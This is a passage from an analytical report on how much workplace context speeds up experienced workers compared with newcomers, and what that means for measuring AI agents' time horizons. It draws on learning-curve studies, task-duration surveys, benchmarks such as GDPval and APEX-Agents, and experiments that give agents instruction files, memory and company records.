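Two other studies found gaps that were small or closed quickly. Andrew Weiss followed newly hired production workers and found that they improved greatly in their first few months but not noticeably after six. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The assistant helped novice and low-skilled agents resolve 34% more issues per hour but had little effect on experienced ones. Agents with two months' tenure who used it did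 as well as agents with more than six months' tenure who didn't.

If the 34% gain also applies to agents with two months' tenure, these results imply that, without AI, agents with six months' tenure were roughly 1.3 times as fast as agents with two. The gap with someone on their first day would be larger. It probably also varied by question. The later version of *Generative AI at Work* reports that the assistant helped most with relatively rare problems, on which agents had less training and experience. An agent with months of experience has seen the common questions many times but may be almost a newcomer to the rare ones.

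### Surgeons at more than one hospital

None of these studies separates context from skill very well, because people who stay in a job usually gain both. Surgeons who work at several hospitals make it easier to separate the two. A surgeon has the same training and ability at each hospital, so if they do better at one, something about that hospital must be responsible.

*The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) found that a heart surgeon's patients at a hospital were less likely to die if the surgeon had recently done more operations there. Recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. This suggests that even very highly trained freelancers don't perform equally well everywhere, apparently because it helps to know a hospital's staff, equipment and routines. Part of the relationship might run the other way, if hospitals send more patients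 to surgeons who are doing well there.

*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* examines 71 surgeons who performed more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new technique appeared. Experience with the same procedure helped more than experience with related ones, but its benefit was also more specific to the hospital where the surgeon gained it. The effects of repetition and context are therefore hard to separate, because a surgeon who repeats an operation at one hospital is also learning how that hospital works.

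Huckman and Pisano measured patient deaths rather than operating times, so their study can't provide a context ratio. It does show that incumbents lose some of their advantage when they move to a new employer, even when their skill stays the same.

Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*, surveyed a representative sample of firms about how their workers' productivity develops. Previous experience only partly made up for a lack of tenure, and how much it helped varied substantially between jobs. This is close to the comparison that matters for time horizons, since METR's contractors have plenty of previous experience and no tenure. The variation between jobs is strong evidence against using the same k for every occupation.

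### A month, a year or five years in

Even within one occupation, k depends on how long the incumbent has been there. The table compares Safelite's installers with an invented software developer. The developer's time for a typical small fix, in minutes, after m months on the codebase is

T(m) = 10 + 110 · e^(−m/12)

This starts at 120 minutes and approaches 10, so a developer eventually becomes about 12 times as fast as on the first day. For the installers, k is the first-month time divided by the later time. The five-year figures combine two of Shaw and Lazear's regressions.

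| Incumbent's tenure | k, installers hired on hourly pay | k, installers hired on piece rates | Invented developer's time | k, invented developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.3 | 1.3 | 111 minutes | 1.1 |
| Six months | 1.6 | 1.6 | 77 minutes | 1.6 |
| One year | 1.7 | 1.5 | 50 minutes | 2.4 |
| Five years | 1.4 | 1.3 | 11 minutes | 11 |

For the installers, the choice of tenure hardly matters after the first few months. Their k even falls in later years, because output peaked in the second year. By the tenth year, output had dropped from 2.9 windshields a day to about 2 on piece rates, and from 2.2 to 1.6 on hourly pay. Shaw and Lazear think boredom and declining effort are more likely causes than lost skill.

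For the developer, the choice of tenure matters more than almost anything else. A horizon of 16 newcomer hours corresponds to nearly 7 hours of work by someone with a year's tenure, but only about an hour and a half by someone with five years', though both would ordinarily be called incumbents.

If the invented team's tenures were spread evenly between zero and five years, its workers' mean time for the fix would be 32 minutes, and k would be 3.8. A team with many recent arrivals, like the Microsoft group in which nearly half the developers were new hires, would have an even lower k. Even accurate times for METR's maintainers would be a poor guide to how long such a team takes.

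This curve may have the wrong shape. It is based on a developer learning steadily over several years, but most of the measured curves are steepest at the start. If developers learned most of the codebase in their first three months, k would be high for nearly everyone on the team. The pattern in Microsoft's check-in data could come from fast learning or from the easier work that newcomers get.

The speed of learning also affects whether k shrinks on longer tasks. A newcomer who would need a year to learn a codebase won't learn much of it during a week-long task, but needs to learn only the parts that the task involves and can spend the whole week on them. So k could shrink on longer tasks even if newcomers take a long time to learn the whole job.

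### Why repository work may be at the high end

A tenfold gap between newcomers and experienced workers doesn't look typical. The estimated gap for installers and support agents is a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, or about 3 for an installer's first windshield. Shaw and Lazear warn that more complex jobs probably take longer to learn, so these figures are likely too low for professional work. But they seem unlikely to be too low by a factor of seven or more in most occupations.

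One reason is that in many jobs, knowing more doesn't shorten much of the work. An installer who fits three windshields a day spends a little under three hours on each, including the drive. If k were 12, a newcomer would spend about four working days on one car. By contrast, a developer can make some fixes in minutes after finding the right line. If an experienced developer makes a fix in 5 minutes and a newcomer needs another 55 to find out what to change, k is 12 even if both type equally fast.

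Codebases also differ from one another more than cars do. A windshield installer can use most of what they learn on one car on the next, at Safelite or anywhere else, but knowing how one company calculates its error margins does little to help a developer find the same code at another. Other jobs with short tasks that depend heavily on local knowledge may have similarly high ratios. For example, a new bookkeeper could take an hour to find out why a long-standing client's invoice looks wrong, when the previous one could have done it in two minutes.

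METR's experiment combined several of these conditions, with mostly very short jobs, internal code and people at the two extremes of familiarity. Changing any one of these would probably lower the ratio. METR later gave an AI agent open-source issues, and the agent's success rate was consistent with a ratio of roughly 1.4 to 4, although those issues were better specified. So even within software, a ratio of 12 is probably nearer the top of the range than the middle.

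For routine work that varies little between employers, a ratio between 1 and 2 is a more reasonable starting point for an already skilled newcomer. For professional work that depends on particular clients, systems or colleagues, the evidence is consistent with almost any ratio between 2 and 10. Differences in task length and in the incumbent's tenure could each explain much of that range.

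## Task durations reported by people who do the job

Learning curves show how much faster workers get, but not how well AI does on their tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey covering thousands of tasks by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People who had worked in an occupation reported how long its tasks take and judged whether AI responses to them were good enough to use. AI succeeded almost as often on long tasks as on short ones. If that is right, the choice between newcomers' and experienced workers' times matters much less for predicting AI success than METR's data suggest.

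### How the survey worked

The researchers kept the O*NET tasks on which, by GPT-4's estimate, a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They then used GPT-5 to turn each task into scenarios of up to about 150 words. In one scenario, a restaurant's till has failed, and someone has to write out three bills by hand, with a happy-hour discount and different taxes on food and alcohol. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios. The responses came from 41 AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025, all now well behind the best models.

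The evaluators came from Prolific, an online platform for paid survey participants. They lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rated five responses to one scenario on a scale from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more counted as a success and meant that a manager would find the response at least minimally sufficient without edits. About 60% of the 60,845 ratings were successes. After strict quality checks, the researchers replaced about 43% of the data they first collected.

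### Whose time the evaluators gave

Mertens and colleagues don't print the wording of their question about duration. They say only that it asked for the time required to complete the task, so it is unclear whose time the evaluators gave. Someone with eight months in a job and someone with twenty years in it could each have given their own time, or both could have tried to imagine a typical colleague's. It is also unclear whether the times include help from AI, which many evaluators would have been using at work when they were surveyed.

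The scenarios' invented workplaces add a further ambiguity. A hotel manager who reads about a 150-room hotel with a broken lift and a wedding on Saturday might estimate how long the weekend's staff schedule would take to write at their own hotel, where they know the staff, which would be an incumbent time. Or they might imagine being new to the hotel in the scenario, which would be closer to a newcomer time.

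The median duration was 2.75 hours. A tenth of the durations were half an hour or less, and another tenth were 25 hours or more. Each is one person's estimate, and nobody was timed doing the tasks. Except in a small pilot, evaluators gave their estimates after seeing the AI responses, which could have influenced them. However, estimates given before and after seeing the responses were almost the same in an appendix's comparison.

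### A nearly flat curve

The study relates success to duration with a formula much like METR's:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β · log₁₀ T

Here p is the chance that a response is good enough and T is the duration in minutes. The logarithm is to base 10, so the slope β is the change in the log-odds of success when a task takes ten times as long. The estimate of β was −0.27, with a standard error of 0.017. At a success rate of 60%, the log-odds are 0.41. Subtracting 0.27 leaves 0.14, which is a success rate of 53%, so a task that takes ten times as long has a success rate less than 7 percentage points lower.

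For comparison, Mertens and colleagues recalculated the slope from METR's data and got −1.08. They don't state the unit, but their direct comparison of the two slopes only makes sense if both are per tenfold increase. The −1.08 is flatter than the curves METR fits to individual AI systems, where an 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon implies a slope of about −2 on this scale. The difference probably comes from pooling systems as different as GPT-2 and o1, which would flatten the curve.

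The MIT researchers considered several reasons why their slope is so much flatter than METR's. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds, which nearly every system can do, but leaving out the shortest ones only changed METR's slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Pooling different AI models might also have flattened the MIT curve, but the curves for individual models weren't systematically steeper. The researchers think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, while much office work can be done acceptably in many ways.

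Subject matter alone can't explain the difference. In the study's March version, which had about 17,000 ratings, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was −0.25, so success depended on duration almost as little in METR's own field as elsewhere. The form of the answer seems to matter more. METR's contractors and AI agents have to produce something that works, whereas the MIT models wrote at most 700 words, however long the task. An evaluator gave a duration of one week for a scenario that asks for a nine-month programme to train future managers at a manufacturing firm. If that duration was for the complete programme but the evaluator judged a two-page outline of it, the AI had to do much less than a week's work.

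In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks such as filing an expense claim across several applications, success depends much more on task duration than in the MIT survey. An AI system passes only if the final state of the computer meets every requirement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes, but they got high partial scores on the longest tasks. A longer task offers more chances to make a mistake, so duration matters much more if a single mistake means failure. A stricter standard didn't have this effect in the MIT survey, where the slope was about as flat when only responses of average or superior quality counted as successes. This may be because an evaluator who judges a short text as a whole can overlook an isolated mistake whichever score they are considering.

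### How large the errors in the durations would have to be

The curve may also be flat because the evaluators' durations are inaccurate. Random errors in T flatten the curve by putting some quick tasks among the long ones and some slow tasks among the short ones. To simulate this, Mertens and colleagues started from METR's slope of −1.08 and added increasing random error to their durations until the slope flattened to −0.27. For that to happen, half of all durations would have to be wrong by more than a factor of 5.5. They consider errors this large implausible and conclude that errors are unlikely to explain the flat curve.

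However, the simulation seems to set the bar too high. To a good approximation,

observed slope = true slope · V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true log-durations, a measure of how widely they are spread, and E is the variance of the errors. The observed slope is a quarter of the true one when E is three times V. The simulation treated the evaluators' durations as the true ones and added errors on top, so it used the whole spread of the reported durations for V. But if the reported durations already contain errors, their spread is V + E, and V is only a quarter of it.

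Assuming that durations and errors both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, adding errors to the reported spread requires a median factor of about 5.5, as the researchers found. If the reported spread already includes the errors, a median factor of 2.4 is enough. The true durations would then have to vary much less than the reported ones, with about a sevenfold range between the 10th and 90th percentiles instead of a fiftyfold one.

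Errors of a factor of 2.4 are plausible. METR's estimates of task length are within a factor of 4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which corresponds to a median error of about a factor of 2. MIT's evaluators had less to go on, since they were estimating how long an invented scenario would take and had never done it. Errors as large as METR's would flatten a slope of −1.08 to about −0.5, which would account for more than half of the difference. The sevenfold range is harder to accept, because the scenarios run from writing out restaurant bills to designing a training programme. But GPT-5 was told to write scenarios that someone could answer well in three pages, so the work may vary less than the reported durations do.

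Another of the study's results is consistent with large errors in the reported durations. The slope was −0.24 with controls for the evaluators' age, education and similar characteristics, and it flattened further, to −0.17, in comparisons of tasks from the same occupation. True durations vary less within an occupation than across the whole economy, while the errors are presumably just as large, so the errors would flatten the slope more. The slope might also be flatter because occupations with longer tasks are harder for AI for reasons other than task length.

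The average reported duration could still be right even if individual reports are far off, as happened with the developers' forecasts in METR's trial. These errors matter little when adding up a job's hours, but they matter a lot when working out which of its tasks AI can do.

### Mixing newcomer and incumbent times

If some evaluators gave newcomer times and others incumbent times, that would add another source of error. This is an inference, since the study doesn't separate the two. If half the evaluators gave each kind, regardless of the task, the mixture would flatten a slope of −1.08 to about −0.85 with a context ratio of 4, and to about −0.36 with a ratio of 12. The flattening at a ratio of 12 would be enough to explain most of the difference, but that ratio seems far too high for most of the occupations in the survey, so mixing probably contributed only a little.

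If everyone reported incumbent times, a constant context ratio would leave the slope unchanged, but a ratio that shrinks on longer tasks would flatten it. If newcomer time is proportional to incumbent time raised to the power a, the slope in incumbent time is a times the slope in newcomer time. The exponent of 0.40 from the six SWE-bench Verified tasks would change the slope from −1.08 to −0.43. However, that exponent stops making sense above about 140 minutes, and more than half of the MIT durations are longer than that.

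The choice of worker also cannot explain why AI does so much better in the MIT survey than on METR's tasks. In the March version, the best models of spring 2024 had a 50% success rate on tasks of about three hours, compared with 8 to 15 minutes on METR's tasks. Horizons measured in experienced workers' time should be shorter than those measured in newcomers' time, so if the survey's evaluators gave experienced workers' times, that would make the survey's horizon shorter than METR's, not longer. The standard of quality had a larger effect. When a response had to be as good as an average worker's, the survey's horizon fell from about three hours to 9 minutes.

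### How much the choice of worker matters on a flat curve

The table shows what happens to a predicted success rate of 60% when every task's duration is multiplied by 12, the average ratio on METR's own code. It also shows how far the 50% horizon moves when an AI system's success rate on every task rises by about one percentage point.

| Curve | Slope per tenfold duration | Success rate after a twelvefold increase | Drop in percentage points | Change in horizon per point of success |
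|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey | −0.27 | 53% | 7 | about 40% |
| METR's data, pooled | −1.08 | 32% | 28 | 9% |
| A typical single system on METR's tasks | about −2 | 15% | 45 | 5% |

If the MIT curve is right, the choice of worker barely affects the estimated chance that AI will do a task acceptably. Even the most extreme measured ratio between newcomers' and experienced workers' times would change that estimate by only 7 percentage points. On METR's curves, the same ratio would make a task that AI usually completes look like one it usually fails.

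But a flat curve doesn't make a horizon in hours any more reliable. A twelvefold error in the durations still changes the horizon twelvefold, and small errors in the success rate matter too. In the July data, pooled over all 41 models, success falls to 60% at about three hours but to 50% only at about 100 hours, which is longer than nearly all the tasks in the survey. If the evaluators were slightly too generous, the 50% horizon could easily be several times too long.

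The same problem affects growth rates. For the leading models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year, or about 10 percentage points. With the researchers' estimated slope of −0.31 for these models, the horizon grows 22-fold each year, doubling every 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues warn that a small upward shift of a flat curve produces a very short doubling time, and they prefer to report the change in success rates.

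### Scenarios that supply the context

The survey also provides little evidence about work that depends on context, because the scenarios supply nearly all of it. The researchers had GPT-5 check that each scenario contained all the information needed to do the task and rewrite those that didn't. In one four-hour scenario, the task is to make slides on the progress of a software project. The scenario includes the delay, the overspend, the state of each milestone, the number of defects, the main risks and what the customer wants. A real project manager would have to collect much of this from colleagues and several computer systems, or would know it from having run the project for five months.

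A professional from another company could do the task as written almost as fast as the project's own manager, so its context ratio should be close to 1. But the four hours may include the time it takes to collect the figures in a real job. If so, the evaluator's time includes gathering context that the AI was given.

In *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's business school, Murray points out that in practice the necessary information may be incomplete, hard to integrate or subject to regulation. The study also warns against reading a 60% success rate as the share of tasks that firms could automate today. The survey is better evidence of how AI performs once someone has gathered and written down the context. It can't show whether success would fall more steeply with duration if the AI had to find the context itself, though this seems likely where longer tasks involve more to find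 out.

### Professionals' times in GDPval and APEX-Agents

Two benchmarks use professionals' times for more realistic work, with files to consult and documents to produce. One is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done and reported how long each takes in the real world. Other members of the occupation checked these times and corrected errors. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues acknowledge that the times could still be too long or too short.

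Even the average time is uncertain. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, the paper gives a mean of 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, in one place and 9.49 hours in another, possibly because the second figure includes the reviewers' estimates as well as the task author's. The median is 5 hours, and a few tasks of up to 100 hours raise the mean, so small differences in how the researchers combined the estimates could change it a great deal.

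AI did best on GDPval tasks that took under two hours, and did steadily worse as tasks got longer. Durations reported by people who do the job can therefore predict AI performance to some degree. The decline isn't directly comparable with MIT's slope, because GDPval's graders judged whether the AI's work was better than an expert's, rather than whether it was good enough to use.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, multiplies GDPval's times by each occupation's median hourly wage. This combines an expert's speed with a median worker's pay. If an expert needs two hours for a task that takes a median-wage worker three hours, the calculation undervalues the task by a third. Patwardhan and colleagues use the same method, and note that median wages probably understate what their experts would cost.

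APEX-Agents is the only one of these projects that checked its estimates against measured times. It comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on each of 33 simulated projects, producing emails, spreadsheets and reports. Professionals then wrote 480 tasks that use these files and estimated how long each would take someone in their field.

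For 96 of the tasks, Mercor had experts who hadn't written or reviewed them do the work from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, while the estimates for those tasks averaged 1.70 hours, which is 24% too high. The paper reports an overestimate of 0.45 hours, or 33%, apparently because it subtracts the 1.37 hours from 1.82, the average estimate for all 480 tasks. Either way, the error in the average is small compared with most of the context ratios measured in software. Vidgen and colleagues don't report how far off the estimates were for individual tasks.

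Newcomers finished faster than people who knew the tasks had estimated, but this doesn't mean that context slowed anyone down. The authors estimated the time a professional would take in the real world, and may have allowed for interruptions or slower colleagues. The simulated projects also contain every file needed for the tasks. An expert new to a project had an average of 166 files to search, much less than an employee might have to know about a client after several years. And 22 of the 33 projects involve only fictional organisations, so no real incumbent with years of experience of them exists.

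### Knowing an occupation and knowing a workplace

A corporate lawyer who takes on an APEX-Agents task has read hundreds of contracts and knows which clauses cause trouble. But the lawyer doesn't know what this client agreed to last year or how the partner in charge likes such advice written. Such lawyers already work in the occupation but are new to the firm, and the same is true of most of METR's contractors.

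The two kinds of familiarity can be separated by adding a third worker. Let G be the time of an able person who is new to both the occupation and the workplace, P the time of a professional from another firm, and I the time of the incumbent. Then

G / I = (G / P) · (P / I)

Suppose someone has to find out why a client's accounts don't balance. An able graduate needs three hours, an accountant from another firm needs one, and the client's usual accountant needs 20 minutes. The graduate takes nine times as long as the usual accountant. A factor of three comes from not knowing accountancy, and the other factor of three, P / I, is a context ratio. Hiring experienced professionals as baseliners removes only the first factor.

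The benchmarks differ in which of these times they come closest to.

| Source of the times | Who supplied them | How | Familiar with the workplace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's HCAST tasks | Contractors | Mostly timed | No |
| MIT survey | People with at least six months in the occupation | Estimated | The workplace is invented |
| GDPval | Authors of the tasks | Self-reported, then reviewed | Probably, for the original work |
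| APEX-Agents, all tasks | Authors of the tasks | Estimated | Only with a simulated project |
| APEX-Agents, 96 tasks | Other professionals | Timed | No |

GDPval's times are probably the closest to I, because the task writers drew on their own jobs. But OpenAI left out tasks that require extensive unwritten knowledge, a firm's own software or communication between people, and supplied the context for the remaining tasks in the instructions and files. An incumbent's advantage over another professional should be smallest on those remaining tasks. GDPval may therefore give a fair estimate of both P and I for self-contained work, but no estimate of either for the work on which they differ most.

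None of the three projects had a firm's own employees and outside professionals do the same tasks. A bank or law firm could make this comparison fairly cheaply by giving a few dozen recent assignments to employees who know the client and to equally experienced colleagues who don't. Until someone does, the evidence for a large gap between P and I comes almost entirely from software.

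## Giving AI agents the background knowledge employees have

AI agents start METR's tests as newcomers, but employers could give an agent the emails, plans and past work that their staff have absorbed, or keep it in the job long enough to learn what they know. The agent would then be more like an experienced worker, and its time horizon would correspond to more of an employee's work. In experiments from 2026, agents gained most from facts they couldn't have worked out, and little from descriptions of material they could read for themselves.

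### Albanie's argument for a sudden rise

In a 2025 comment on METR's time horizon paper, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie argued for giving AI agents more context. The argument starts from the gap in task times between METR's contractors and maintainers, which Albanie rounds to a factor of ten and attributes mostly to the maintainers' earlier onboarding.

Models read far faster than people, but agents lack access to most of what a new employee sees, such as chats with other developers, future plans, emails and past issues. Albanie calls this unused information a "context overhang". Much of it is in formats meant for people, and sharing it is a security risk, but he expects companies to overcome both problems because the information is valuable. Agents should then get at least most of the benefit staff get from onboarding. They might get more, since an agent could draw on 10,000 emails and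 100,000 chat threads.

Many long, valuable tasks depend on context, while the tasks METR used to measure its time-horizon trend need little. Albanie therefore expected that as agents were given more context, their time horizons on realistic long tasks would rise faster than the trend, sharply at first and then more smoothly once they had the most useful information.

If an agent has a horizon of H newcomer hours and the context ratio is k, giving the agent an incumbent's full advantage over newcomers would raise its horizon in incumbent hours from H/k to H. If k is 10, that is a one-off gain of 3.3 doublings, or almost two years of progress at the seven-month doubling time in METR's 2025 paper.

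The weakest step is applying a ratio from jobs of 5 to 20 minutes to long tasks, because a long task can depend heavily on context and still have a low ratio. If a newcomer needs 30 hours to learn a project's background, a task that takes an experienced worker 10 hours will take the newcomer 4 times as long, but a 160-hour task will take only 1.2 times as long. Albanie also acknowledges that METR probably selected its staff for ability at this kind of work, and onboarding wouldn't give an agent that ability.

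Horizons did later grow faster than the old trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's 2026 figures, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. But this doesn't confirm Albanie's explanation, because all the tasks METR added to its suite in January 2026 came from HCAST, whose tasks need little context. The post links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and error.

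### METR's argument from the new hire

Kwa and colleagues expected agents to gain context differently, by learning a job as employees do. They chose a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, as a milestone partly because new hires begin to finish onboarding and produce value at around that point. An agent that could handle a month of work could learn a job this way and then do tasks that depend on context. The month is a rough figure, as they cite onboarding times from a few weeks to more than a year and add that employees often become useful midway through.

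In Albanie's argument, someone supplies the context, so the gain could come as soon as companies open their records. In METR's, the agent earns it, so the gain has to wait until agents can work on something for long enough. Let O be the hours a newcomer needs to learn the background, and s the hours an incumbent needs for the task. For an even chance of success, an agent that learns on the job needs

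H ≥ O + s

while an agent that already has the context needs only H ≥ s. If O is 100 hours, a horizon of 40 hours is too short for an agent to learn the job at all, but 167 hours leaves 67 for the work itself. An agent that remembers what it learned needs those 100 hours only once. One that starts afresh needs them for every task.

The milestone may be close. With a horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, both from Faisal's report, agents would reach 167 hours in about seven months, or around mid-2027. However, METR's tasks come with the information needed to do them, so an agent could finish a month-long task without having to find out, for example, which colleague knows why a client gets a discount.

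Some evidence suggests that agents have become better at using their own experience. Albanie noted that on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning problems, agents did best when they split their time between several fresh attempts and kept the best result. *EdgeBench* (2026) found the reverse for Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 other tasks, where one continuous 12-hour run beat the best of six separate two-hour runs. In each run, though, the agent was learning a single task, which is much less than learning how an organisation works.

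### Instruction files and manuals

The simplest way to supply context is a file of instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. More than 60,000 public code repositories have one, often named AGENTS.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four AI models on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories. Files written by the developers raised success by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files generated by the agents lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance. Both kinds made the agents take more steps, and the generated files raised costs by 23%.

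The agents did follow the instructions. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of how a repository was organised didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports similar results for two agents on 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without the context file and 55.6% with it, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. An experiment this small would often miss even a 30-point difference. Khatri also examined the near misses and found mistakes in design and implementation, which no fact in the file would have prevented.

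In one of Khatri's repositories, the file may have saved time without changing the success rate. The file included a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner, though on only five tasks. The context ratio in people also measures a difference in speed, but an agent's time horizon improves only if the agent succeeds more often.

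These results are weak evidence against Albanie, who meant old conversations and decisions that the code doesn't record. The developers' files in Gloaguen and colleagues' test averaged only 641 words, and many described code that the agent could read anyway. Public manuals can be redundant too. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found no clear benefit from giving agents the official documentation for business software, perhaps because the models' training had already covered it.

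Private facts can matter far more. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built 15 tasks around conventions that nobody could guess, such as using 235 instead of 240 as a baseline figure. Claude Opus 4.8 never succeeded without the conventions and succeeded in 68.0% of runs with them. The tasks were meant to be impossible without this information, so the 0% success rate doesn't show how often real work depends on such facts. But the experiment shows that a few kilobytes of the right text can be enough for an agent to succeed at a task it would otherwise fail.

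### Memory of earlier work

Employees also learn from their past work. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent solve 3 to 35 earlier tasks from a repository while a memory system kept notes. The agent then attempted a later task from SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers had removed earlier tasks that gave away the later task's solution.

On 133 hard tasks, the agent succeeded 35.3% of the time without memory and 35.3% to 42.6% of the time with it, depending on the memory system and the choice of earlier tasks. The gains were small partly because memory also caused failures. The researchers traced 115 failures to it and found that the agent tended to reuse an old solution without checking that it still fitted. Unrelated history tended to make this worse. On 50 tasks that the agent normally solved, it succeeded 94.0% of the time without memory and slightly less often,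 on average, with a history that included unrelated work.

Giving the agent full records of its earlier attempts, instead of notes, cut the number of steps by about a third. Success on the hard tasks rose to at most 39.6%, so here too context reduced effort more than it raised the success rate.

The experiment probably understates how much memory could help in a private codebase. The repositories are well known, so the model had probably seen much of their code in training and was hardly a newcomer even without memory. The experiment also used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and at most 35 earlier tasks, far fewer than a maintainer completes in several years.

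*SkillsBench* (2026) tests how written guides to particular kinds of work affect agents' success. The guides contain general know-how as well as context. Guides prepared by people raised three agents' success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points. When the agents wrote their own guides first, their success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no guide. *FinSkillBench* (2026) also found that self-written guides rarely improved accuracy in investment management.

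The gains from guides written by people seem to be real. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found problems with the grading or definition of three SkillsBench tasks whose average gain was 74.6 points. If all tasks count equally, leaving out those three lowers the overall gain from 18.7 points to about 17.

The failure of self-written guides is weak evidence about METR's argument, because the agents wrote them before trying the work. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that improves guides automatically. On the same benchmark, its guides raised success from 45.5% to 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for guides written by people. Agents may therefore be able to gain useful know-how if they have some way to find out what works.

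### Finding the right document

Giving an agent access to a company's records doesn't ensure that it finds what it needs. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real company's records and tested three agents on eight tasks. In some runs, the agents could open every file that an employee in the relevant role could see, which meant 775 files for several tasks. In others, they got only the files that an industry expert had chosen for the task, typically nine.

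The agents met 68.0% of the requirements with all the files and 76.7% with the expert's selection, a difference of 8.7 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). When the agents found the evidence they needed, their pass rates were about the same in both conditions, at 84% and 83%. The extra files lowered scores mainly because the agents missed relevant files. There was little sign that the surplus text confused agents once they had found the right ones.

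This is fairly encouraging for Albanie's argument, since the agents did most of the work without anyone sorting the files for them. Selecting files also took the experts time, which the pass rates don't measure. If an expert spends 20 minutes choosing files for a task that would take them an hour, the agent can save them at most 40 minutes.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Much of what employees know isn't in any file. *Hivemind* (2026) says this is mainly because people are too busy to explain what they know or have few informal conversations in which to pass it on, and less because they deliberately keep it secret. Epoch AI gives the example of an email that follows up on a conversation about a project. An AI system can't answer it properly without knowing what the two people discussed. Companies could record more conversations, but this would raise privacy and security problems,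 and many people wouldn't want it.

The best agents can sometimes piece together a fact that no document states. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight questions about a simulated company. In one example, the sales records list timing as the reason for a cancelled purchase, but on a recorded call the customer blames an outage. The best agent answered correctly in 18 of 24 attempts, while four of the six models were correct in at most 6. When a question or document stated all the rules, the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly.

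Agents can get other information only by asking for it. On 50 tasks in *BizAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded 43.3% of the time by default and 50.0% when it was given the right business documents. When the customer's opening request contained everything the customer knew, success rose to 70.0%. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, spread the information and permissions for 18 customer-service tasks across six participants. Success fell for all four models, though for two of them the drop could have been due to chance. An agent that has to gather its own context would need to be good at asking for information, which METR's self-contained tasks don't test.

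### A baseline that moves

The horizon formula can convert some of these gains to a common scale, the reduction in task length that would produce the same gain. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, for example, a tenfold reduction would raise a success rate of 35% to about 80%. The last column gives the equivalent reduction for each experiment.

| What the agent got | Source | Success without | Success with | Equivalent reduction in task length |
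|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file (Claude Code) | Khatri | 53.3% | 55.6% | 1.1 times |
| Memory of earlier tasks, best result | Chen and colleagues | 35.3% | 42.6% | 1.4 times |
| The right business documents | *BizAgentBench* | 43.3% | 50.0% | 1.4 times |
| Guides prepared by people | *Skill∞* | 45.5% | 56.4% | 1.7 times |
| Everything the customer knew | *BizAgentBench* | 43.3% | 70.0% | 3.6 times |

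These conversions are rough because the slope comes from METR's tasks and may not hold on other benchmarks. Also, none of the experiments gave an agent everything an experienced employee knows. Still, the gains are well short of the factor of ten in Albanie's argument.

If context helps an agent as much as shortening the task by a factor g would, the formula becomes

p = σ(β · (log H − log(k·s/g)))

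and a horizon of H newcomer hours corresponds to H·g/k incumbent hours. An agent with no context has a g of 1, so newcomer time describes it. If g equals k, the agent has an incumbent's full advantage, and H can be compared directly with incumbents' times. For a horizon of 40 hours and a k of 4, the equivalent is 10 incumbent hours with no added context, 14 with a g of 1.4, and 40 with a g of 4.

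Better access to context could therefore speed up the trend in incumbent hours for a while. If H grew tenfold in a year while g rose from 1 to 4, the horizon in incumbent hours would grow fortyfold. Growth would return to tenfold a year once g stopped rising. The timing would vary between employers. A software company that keeps its discussions in writing could onboard an agent sooner than a law firm that has to keep each client's files separate.

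The time spent on onboarding also matters. If employees spend 40 hours preparing records for an agent that then does 200 tasks, the preparation adds only 12 minutes per task. For a single task, the preparation could easily take more time than the agent saves.

Human times need the same care in benchmarks that supply context. If an agent gets a year of project discussions while the contractor gets only the task description, the agent's horizon will look longer partly because the contractor lacked that context. Albanie wanted a study that measured people's onboarding time separately from their task time. Those two figures would show how much an agent could gain from context on tasks of each length.

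## Matching a time horizon to occupational tasks: one mapping reworked

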